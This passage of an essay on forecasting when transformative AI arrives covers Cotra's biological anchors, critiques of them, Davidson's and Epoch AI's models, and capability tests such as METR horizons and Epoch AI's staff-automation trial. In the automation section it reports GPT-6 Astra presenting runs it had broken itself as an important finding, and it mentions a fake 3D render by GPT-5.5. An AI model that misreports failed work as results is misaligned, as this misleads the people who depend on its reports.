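- Skills may carry over. A network that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers might apply them to much larger ones.
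- The lessons that take a long time to learn may be simple. She imagined a game character that has to work many complicated joints in order to move, and gets its reward only after going left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk takes a lot of practice. Learning to go left takes very few examples, even though each one is long.

Real training would mix all of these, and Cotra tried a simple model of the mixture. The horizons run from 1 second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. Some fraction of the training goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next one, and so on. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and about 4.4 years if it is 20%. That changes the compute needed for training by a factor of roughly 150,000, and nobody knows how to measure the fraction.

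The choice of horizon depends on the dispute over what determines how much compute training needs. Someone who thinks that learning from long attempts is unavoidable should favour the long horizon and expect training to take about 10³⁸ FLOP, while someone who thinks that long tasks break up into short ones should favour the short horizon, at about 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra considered medium horizons most likely, giving them a 30% probability, compared with 20% for short and 15% for long.

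### The genome as a shortcut

Cotra's genome anchor is a version of the long-horizon calculation that uses less compute. Evolution selected among genomes, which are short recipes for building brains, rather than setting each connection in the brain separately. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so she assumed a model with about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte, that does as much computing as her other brain-sized models. She kept the horizon long, between 1 and 32 years. A model with so few parameters needs far fewer training samples, so the median falls to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

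She doubted that researchers could build such a model soon. It would use each parameter more than ten million times per second, while ordinary networks use each one at most about a thousand times. To design one, researchers would have to work out how the genome builds a brain, or find something equally good. The video game example also counts against the idea. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so training the fast game learner on one hour-long sample per byte of genome would have cost less than $3 million. People had tried to build models that learn like this, and at that price somebody should have succeeded. She still gave the genome anchor 10%, partly because it might be a good guess at how much of an ordinary network's training has to use long samples.

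Cotra's six anchors, with the probability she left for none of them being enough, were:

| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain for 32 years, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ (10²⁸ after adjustment) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Samples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Samples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
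| Neural network, long horizon | Samples of up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of DNA, long samples | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

### What would it take to repeat evolution?

For the evolution anchor, Cotra needed the number of animals alive at a typical moment and how much computing each one did. Most animals are tiny. There are perhaps 10²¹ nematodes, a kind of small worm, and she allowed each of them 10,000 FLOP/s. On those figures, the world's worms together do slightly more computing than all living people. She therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode, and put the time since the first neurons at about 10¹⁶ seconds:

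10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is the extreme case of the evaluation view. It treats each animal's life as an attempt and the number of its offspring as the score, and it counts the computation in every attempt since nervous systems first evolved. Cotra used it as a rough upper bound and thought it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough.

One objection is that the calculation includes the animals but not the world they lived in. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected attempts to put a price on that world. Nuño Sempere's addition came to somewhere between 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and at least 4 × 10²⁹, which makes no visible difference to 10⁴¹. A blogger called meanderingmoose assumed a simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules and got 10⁶⁰. Ege Erdil started from the energy that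 the Earth receives from the Sun, converted it into computing at the physical minimum energy per operation, and got 10⁴⁵. (Some accounts attribute the 10⁴⁵ to Cotra, but her own figure is 10⁴¹.)

Nearly all of this spread comes from different assumptions about how detailed the simulated world has to be. An animal learning to find food needs obstacles, rivals and things to eat, but it probably doesn't need every molecule in the rocks. Nobody knows how coarse a world could be and still produce intelligence, and Ahuja and Schmidt gave up on that question after about 15 hours. They also redid Erdil's calculation with the energy efficiency of a human brain, and then of a whole human body, and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These results are close to Cotra's number, but that is weak confirmation, since the choice of efficiency alone changed the answer by more than four orders of magnitude.

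Another objection is that evolution wasted most of its effort, so 10⁴¹ is far too high. Cotra largely agreed. The number of worms depends on how many the soil can feed, regardless of how many a search for intelligence needs. Survival is partly luck, so one animal's survival is weak evidence of a better brain, and engineers could design cleaner tests. She pointed out that AlphaStar's training run amounted to less than one second of evolution's computing. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. By the same measure, Llama 3's run would amount to about four seconds. She nevertheless left the anchor at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as the chemistry inside early animals.

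The remaining objection would push the figure up. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined whether our own existence biases inferences from evolution. Anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve intelligence must live on a planet where it happened. If it happens on only one planet in a million, the people on that planet would still see a single successful history, and they might conclude that one planet's worth of evolution is normally enough. The expected amount of computing before a success would really be a million times larger. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil's correction for this effect raises the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

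Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that the bias cannot affect. Human existence required clever ancestors, but not clever octopuses or crows. Octopuses evolved complex learning separately from vertebrates, and their last common ancestor had at most a very simple nervous system, which suggests that evolving this much intelligence isn't a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a version of the argument from evolution largely holds, although how much correction it needs depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. The octopus evidence can't show how hard the last step to human intelligence was, because only one lineage has taken it.

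### Two critics

To turn a probability distribution over compute into a forecast of dates, Cotra estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, spending on it would grow and algorithms would improve. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that forecasters had been deriving dates from biology for decades without ever getting informative results. He expected human-level AI to come from new methods, and thought that nobody could calculate what those methods would need from today's methods and an animal's brain. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander illustrates the argument with aeroplanes, which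 people could build in 1920 but not in 1900, and notes that the change didn't come from doing the old thing more efficiently.

One answer is that Cotra's model already covers new methods through its term for algorithmic progress. With unlimited computing, a program could play perfect Go today by searching through every possible game, so in that sense every later advance in Go only reduced the computing needed. Alexander's 2022 post also gives a reply to this. A Victorian engineer could have said that people could already reach space by standing a long enough ship on its end and climbing it, and that anything better was just a more efficient ship. The reply is a good one, because any invention can be described afterwards as a gain in efficiency, but a forecaster who assumes a steady percentage gain each year won't predict it.

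Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had never made about how transformative AI would be developed. He also defended a more modest use of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If known methods would be enough by some date, an unexpected invention can only bring that date forward, so Yudkowsky's objection does not undermine the bound. This argument supports the bound but not the median year that Cotra published, which many people relied on. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which her report was the second most common source that people deferred to on when transformative AI will arrive.

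The blogger Nostalgebraist made a different complaint, which Alexander also describes. If computing keeps getting cheaper, as it long has under Moore's law, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable, even enough to repeat evolution, and the date depends mostly on the growth rate. Nostalgebraist also noticed that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested mainly on one paper about image classifiers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* similarly points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute distribution, which covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the growth rates that turn it into a date.

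Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out what follows from them is still useful. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Cotra chose the right growth rates.

### Checking the growth rates

Cotra had acknowledged this weakness in her forecast, writing in a passage that Alexander quotes that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers until each one matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on an image benchmark and measure their progress, which they can't do for a machine that doesn't exist yet. She estimated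 progress at about 30% a year, which halves the requirement roughly every two years and eight months.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to her model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he estimated the compute requirement in the same way but added the effect of AI on its own development. He divided research on software and chips into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up, and effective compute grows faster still. The gap between an AI that can do 20% of tasks and one that can do all of them therefore matters a great deal in his framework. Adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

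Alexander reports that John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions in 2025 against Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since. Physical training compute had been growing 3.6 times a year and algorithms had been getting 3.0 times more efficient each year, so effective compute was growing 10.7 times a year (the factors are rounded). Alexander says Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. That figure may be slightly confused, because it is the same as his figure for physical compute alone, and the original settings of Davidson's interactive model give only about 2.5. On Alexander's figures, most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which was 3.0 times a year instead of the expected 1.3. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to about 2030.

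Alexander attributes the mistake to the simplicity of AlexNet's image task. Researchers had already found most of the improvements available for it, while there was still plenty of room to improve at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other estimates close to Epoch AI's, all of roughly three- or fourfold gains a year, though it is disputed whether such figures measure better algorithms or something else.

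A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Start from a training run of 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and take Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ as the target:

- growing 3.6 times a year: about 21 years, or 2041
- growing 10.7 times a year: about 11 years, or 2031

The calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on future growth, which is one reason her own date was later. If the long-horizon anchor is correct, the target is 10³⁸, over 3,000 times higher, which adds about six years at the slower rate and three to four at the faster one. Nostalgebraist was right about where the forecast was most sensitive, although he singled out Moore's law and the biggest forecasting error was about algorithms.

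While effective compute grows tenfold each year, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement shifts the arrival date of human-level AI by only three years. So even if it did arrive in 2030, the date would be weak evidence about which anchor was closest. If growth slowed sharply, the requirement would affect the date much more, because each additional factor of ten would take years to reach.

### Was only one number wrong?

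Alexander partly defends Cotra's model. He thinks she was right that more compute would drive progress, and that better algorithms would act like extra compute. Her strangest anchors hardly affected the forecast because the highest and lowest cancelled out, and using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date. He thinks a few wrong growth rates, especially the one for algorithms, spoiled an otherwise good model.

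Critics of this defence dispute that the anchors were harmless. Rough guesses can work well when each one is fairly close. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, some of the errors will usually cancel, and the product will typically be off by a factor of about five. But Cotra's horizon alone could be anywhere within nine orders of magnitude. Averaging helps when several measurements of the same thing contain random errors, but her anchors are six incompatible accounts of why intelligence takes so much compute. The two extreme accounts may cancel out only because she chose them symmetrically, so this doesn't show that the middle one is right.

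They also disagree with Alexander about new methods. Since 2024, companies have improved their models partly by letting them reason at length before answering, which uses more inference compute. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critics see this move to longer reasoning as the sort of change Yudkowsky predicted, because the improvement came from something Cotra's model didn't measure. Alexander acknowledges the change but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. His view has some merit, since longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive and at some point costs more than paying a person. Yudkowsky has done better on the date so far. He once gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, while Cotra's model gave roughly a 10% chance by 2031.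 By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra's model for using a wide range of values for the compute requirement but single values for key growth rates, including the rate of algorithmic progress. This made the forecast date seem more certain than it should have. A range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates, even with the same central guess.

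Alexander also argues that events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet still aren't AGI. This confuses two kinds of horizon. Alexander is describing the length of task a finished system can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience a model needs during training before it gets useful feedback. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback on every token, can now do a task that takes a person hours, that is evidence that training on short samples carries over to long tasks. Cotra had listed this as a reason to expect a short horizon, so recent progress makes her 10³¹ FLOP more plausible than it seemed in 2020. But companies have also begun training their models on longer attempts, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from next-token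 prediction alone.

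## What do today's AI systems show about how much compute is enough?

In 2020 Cotra had to guess how neural networks much larger than those of the time would behave. Companies have since trained some of these larger networks, using over a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI and Meta published the figures below for GPT-3 and Llama 3, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates. The last column shows each figure divided by the lifetime anchor, 10²⁴ FLOP.

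| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Llama 3 (largest) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | over 10²⁶ | over 100 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3 as the first model in its database above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 needed a very large computing cluster. The H100, the Nvidia chip common in such clusters at the time, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would take nearly five months to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

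There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Spending is only a rough guide. Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, but that presumably includes experiments and customers' use as well as final training runs. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores when other details are scarce. Researchers can't use such an estimate to work out how capability depends on compute, because it already relies on an assumption about that relationship.

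### Five hundred lifetimes

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives a lifetime total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so Grok 4 used between 5 and 50,000 lifetimes' worth of compute. That range is too wide to conclude that a person learns 500 times as efficiently as Grok 4 did. They also learned different things. Grok 4 can answer questions about law, chemistry and medicine in many languages, which is more than any one person learns in 32 years, but it did not replace the professionals in those fields.

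We also can't infer much from the ratio about how quickly either would learn a new job. Epoch AI's EBR-bench comes closer to testing this by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reports little evidence that the models learned from experience. A person would normally improve after playing the same game twenty times.

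A fairer test of the anchor uses Cotra's adjusted medians, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. In 2020 terms, Grok 4's compute comes to:

- if algorithms improved threefold each year: 5 × 10²⁶ × 3⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP
- if they improved 30% each year, as Cotra assumed: 5 × 10²⁶ × 1.3⁵ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP

At the faster rate, Grok 4 exceeded the higher median by a factor of more than ten, while at the slower rate it fell between the two medians. The record so far supports Cotra's low confidence in this anchor, at least for machines that learn the way current ones do.

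### How close are the newest systems?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, roughly a sixtyfold rise in two and a half years, though a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, which suggests that better training methods and longer reasoning produced much of the rise.

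The time-horizon measure has since reached its limit. METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, but warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, too few failures remain to fit a curve. The time horizon therefore can't distinguish between the strongest models of late 2026.

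Sixteen hours also seems to overstate how close agents are to human researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This suggests that agents succeed about half the time on tasks of around two or three hours. They also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to score, while a research task often depends on a colleague's half-documented code or on knowing what the team is trying to find out.

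Another measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in early November, so the gap between the two scores may not be exact. The index is good for ranking models and following trends, but it has no point marked "human-level", so a rise of eight points doesn't show how much further there is to go.

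Progress may also be faster than public scores suggest. METR investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range: 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. Part of the evidence came from unreleased Anthropic models. If METR is right, the same chips now produce more progress than they did in 2024, and a forecast based only on physical compute will underestimate how fast AI improves.

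Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its launch, calls it "almost" AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He says "almost" because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It compared 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. His examples are impressive, but one person's trial, without a fixed standard or a failure rate, is weak evidence of how often an employer could rely on the model.

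### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a stricter test, which began in February 2026 when Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to automate parts of his own job. The AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change before 2030.

In October his colleagues turned the idea into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it covers six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The tasks fall into five categories, and the models have to gather context and use tools much as an employee would. For each task, Epoch AI has a rubric listing what it would expect from a member of staff. A model's score is the percentage of items it satisfies, and at 100% Epoch AI would be willing to hand the task over to the model.

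The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had handed it in. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement:

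- GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.
- Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a cluttered chart with far too much information on it. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

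The newer models didn't meet the standard for an employee either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November on real tasks from Epoch AI. All six fell short, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This is better evidence about jobs than a benchmark score, but it has limits. The sample is small, with eleven tasks from one research organisation, and the work is judged partly on house style, which a new human employee would also need time to learn. Epoch AI also removes tasks once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Because Epoch AI removes the easiest tasks, the test will tend to show AI failing even if AI has taken over much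 of the original job.

The Remote Labor Index offers a broader check, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. When it appeared in late 2025, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of about 16% for Claude Fable 5, more than six times as high in under a year. The compute that went into these models, with the methods their developers used, still hasn't been enough to meet the panel definition of AGI or anything close to it.

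### The Direct Approach, step by step

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, uses measurements of existing models to estimate the compute that would be enough. It starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Barnett and Besiroglu reason that a model could do much of what scientists do if it imitated their writing so well that an expert judge would need to read an enormous amount to tell its writing from theirs. The scaling law gives the amount of training such a model would need.

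**1. The model's excess error** is L − E, its loss L minus E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. For Llama 3, it is about 0.12 nats per token, given the model's parameter and token counts and the constants Epoch AI uses (A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28). A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.4 bits.

**2. Turn the error into evidence.** Imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token. When the text is human, each token moves the judge's log odds towards the right answer by L − E on average. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence. So

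tokens the ideal judge needs ≈ 2.2 ÷ (L − E)

For Llama 3, that is about 19 tokens.

**3. Adjustment for human judges.** People don't know these probabilities and miss most of the clues. Epoch AI asked its staff to estimate how many times more text a human judge would need, and used the median estimate of 53. On that estimate, a person would need about 1,000 tokens, or two pages, to identify Llama 3.

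The fourth step is to choose a length that matters. Epoch AI based its choice on the scientific paper, which averages about 5,600 tokens. An internal poll produced a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens, the ideal judge needs 21,000 ÷ 53 ≈ 400, and the excess error has to fall to 2.2 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.0055, about a twentieth of Llama 3's.

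**5. Find the cheapest model with that error.** Many combinations of parameters and tokens give an excess error of 0.0055. The one that minimises 6 × N × D has about 9 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens:

6 × (9 × 10¹⁴) × (2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 10³⁴ FLOP

This calculation uses only the central values and the algorithms of 2023. Epoch AI instead draws each input from a range and repeats the calculation many times. Because the result is an upper bound, it then shrinks the figure's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP to five-sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale, which would turn 10³⁴ into about 3 × 10³¹. It also lowers the probability of values around 10²⁵, since models trained with about that much compute had not transformed the economy. When Epoch AI added growth in spending and improvements in chips and algorithms, its 2023 model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median arrival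 year of 2029, though Epoch AI said these were not its overall views.

### How much does the bound depend on guesses?

The method has an advantage over the biological anchors, because it uses measurements of the kind of system people actually build. But its answer is extremely sensitive. With these exponents, halving the excess error takes about 90 times the compute, so a modest mistake in any early step becomes a huge one by the end. Changing one input at a time and leaving the rest at their central values gives:

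| Input changed | Values tried | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| How much worse people are than the ideal judge | 290 times, 10 times | 2 × 10²⁹ to 7 × 10³⁸ |
| Length of text | 5,600 tokens instead of 21,000 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Both exponents, α and β | 0.05 higher, 0.05 lower | 2 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10⁴⁰ |

The first row covers the middle 70% of Epoch AI's range for a factor it calls perhaps the most subjective of all, since there was no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a machine. The effect in the last row is slightly overstated, because refitting the law with different exponents would also change A and B, which would cancel some of the effect. Even so, there is very little reason to trust a curve fitted to 2022 models at an error twenty times lower than Llama 3's. The assumption that scientific text follows the same law as the internet text used for the original fit also needs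 testing.

Passing the judge might not be enough, because a paper can look exactly like a scientist's work and still report an experiment that went wrong. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot study, for example, someone reading only the write-up might have mistaken the failed runs for a discovery, an error that checking the token limit would have prevented. A perfect imitation of scientists' writing would have to avoid such errors as often as scientists do, but a judge with a limited amount of text and no access to the laboratory can't establish that it does.

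A system can also reach human-level performance without passing the judge. Chess programs win with moves that no human would play. Developers now train models by scoring their attempts at tasks, as well as on human text, so a future system might do excellent research in a style that a judge would easily recognize as a machine's. The upper bound is still useful if the scaling law holds and the guess about human judges is roughly right, but its uncertainty is currently nearly as wide as the disagreement between the biological anchors.

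### Spending on answers instead of training

The estimates so far put all the effort into training. A developer can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more inference compute, either to reason at greater length or to make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

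A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Someone could therefore use 22 times as much compute on each problem instead of training a model that succeeds 90% of the time on the first try.

For this to work, somebody has to recognise the successful attempt, which is much harder for a design or a business plan than for a program that either runs or crashes. The Center for AI Safety describes a fake 3D render by GPT-5.5 that a judge could catch only by opening the project and inspecting its geometry, which AI judges don't do reliably. Attempts are also seldom fully independent, since a model that misunderstands the question once will probably misunderstand it again.

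Finding security flaws suits this approach unusually well because an attack either works or it doesn't. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Mantell and Stewart, yet a modest inference budget was enough for a task that once required a skilled specialist. We can't tell from the price alone how much less inference compute a better-trained model would have needed.

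Comparisons between models are even harder to interpret, because the models differ in training as well as in how much they compute per answer. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 scored highest and cost more than $31 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 4 cents. None of the cheapest models came near the top. Prices also change fast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost.

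Whether it takes less compute overall to train a model more or to let it use more inference depends on how often people will use it. Suppose a version of Llama 3 with a tenth of the training compute could match the original by using ten times the inference compute. Training it would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ fewer FLOP. If an ordinary task takes the original 100,000 tokens, or 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the weaker version uses an extra 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per task, which cancels the saving after about 47 million tasks. A company with hundreds of millions of customers would therefore do better with the fully trained version, while a government that wanted a few thousand very good answers might do better with the weaker one. So a requirement stated in training FLOP is incomplete unless it also includes the amount of inference allowed for each task.

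### What could someone train by 2030?

In Epoch AI's median projection, training compute keeps growing 4.6 times a year until 2030, when the largest cluster costs $200 billion. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would lead to a training run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the beginning of 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI examined limits on power, chips, data and communication between chips, and estimated that the largest feasible run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4.

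One reason to prefer the lower figure is that training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach about nine months around May 2027. Instead of starting a run longer than that, a developer would usually do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. If nothing else made up for this limit, the largest run at the beginning of 2030 would be about 2.5 times smaller than projected, which brings 5 × 10²⁹ down to 2 × 10²⁹.

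The amount investors spend matters more. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investors lose patience and the largest cluster costs only $30 billion, while in its aggressive scenario they spend $1 trillion. If compute rises in proportion to spending, those scenarios imply roughly 7 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Comparing a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the estimated requirements requires converting it to the equivalent compute under the algorithms each estimate assumes. The last column does this and assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

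| Estimate | Algorithms of | FLOP required | The 2030 run in the same units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, short horizon | 2020 | 10³¹ | 10³⁴ |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁴ |
| Cotra, long horizon | 2020 | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ |
| Davidson, 20% of cognitive tasks | 2022 | 10³² | 10³³ |
| Davidson, AGI | 2022 | 10³⁶ | 10³³ |
| Direct Approach, central values | 2023 | 10³⁴ | 4 × 10³² |
| Direct Approach, moved towards 10²⁵ | 2023 | 3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10³² |

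On these figures, a 2030 run would be enough for the short-horizon anchor and Davidson's 20% AI, and would come within a factor of three of Cotra's medium-horizon median. It would fall nearly a thousandfold short of Davidson's AGI. Crox's date of about 2030 depends on the feedback in Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up its own development. Without that feedback, effective compute would keep growing about 14-fold a year at best, and closing the gap would take nearly three more years.

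In the AI Futures Project's more recent model, forecasters estimate how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then project when growth in effective compute will produce it. This ties the forecast to what AI systems can do instead of to a fixed FLOP requirement or the size of a brain. But METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the forecasters think an Automated Coder would need a far longer one, so they have to set the required horizon, the most important number in the model, largely by judgement.

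## How much data does human-level learning need?

Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given amount of compute produces the best model when there are about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030 would use about 800 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. People become competent adults with a tiny fraction of that data. Companies may run out of text long before they run out of chips, so it matters a great deal whether machines could learn from as little data as people do.

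### A person against a language model

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. At the top rate, a 20-year-old has heard 140 million. Reading for an hour a day at 250 words per minute adds about 55 million over ten years, so 200 million words is a generous total for a young adult. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, which makes that roughly 270 million tokens. For Llama 3, the ratio is

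15.6 trillion ÷ 270 million ≈ 58,000

For Qwen 3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba that trained on 36 trillion tokens, it is about 130,000.

More accurate counts of the words people hear won't much change the gap between their exposure to language and that of language models. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of the AI industry, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day would hear 105 million words by the age of four, which it calls a "ludicrously high estimate". Llama 3 was trained on over 20,000 times as much language as a person would hear by the age of 20 at that rate.

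### Is the comparison fair?

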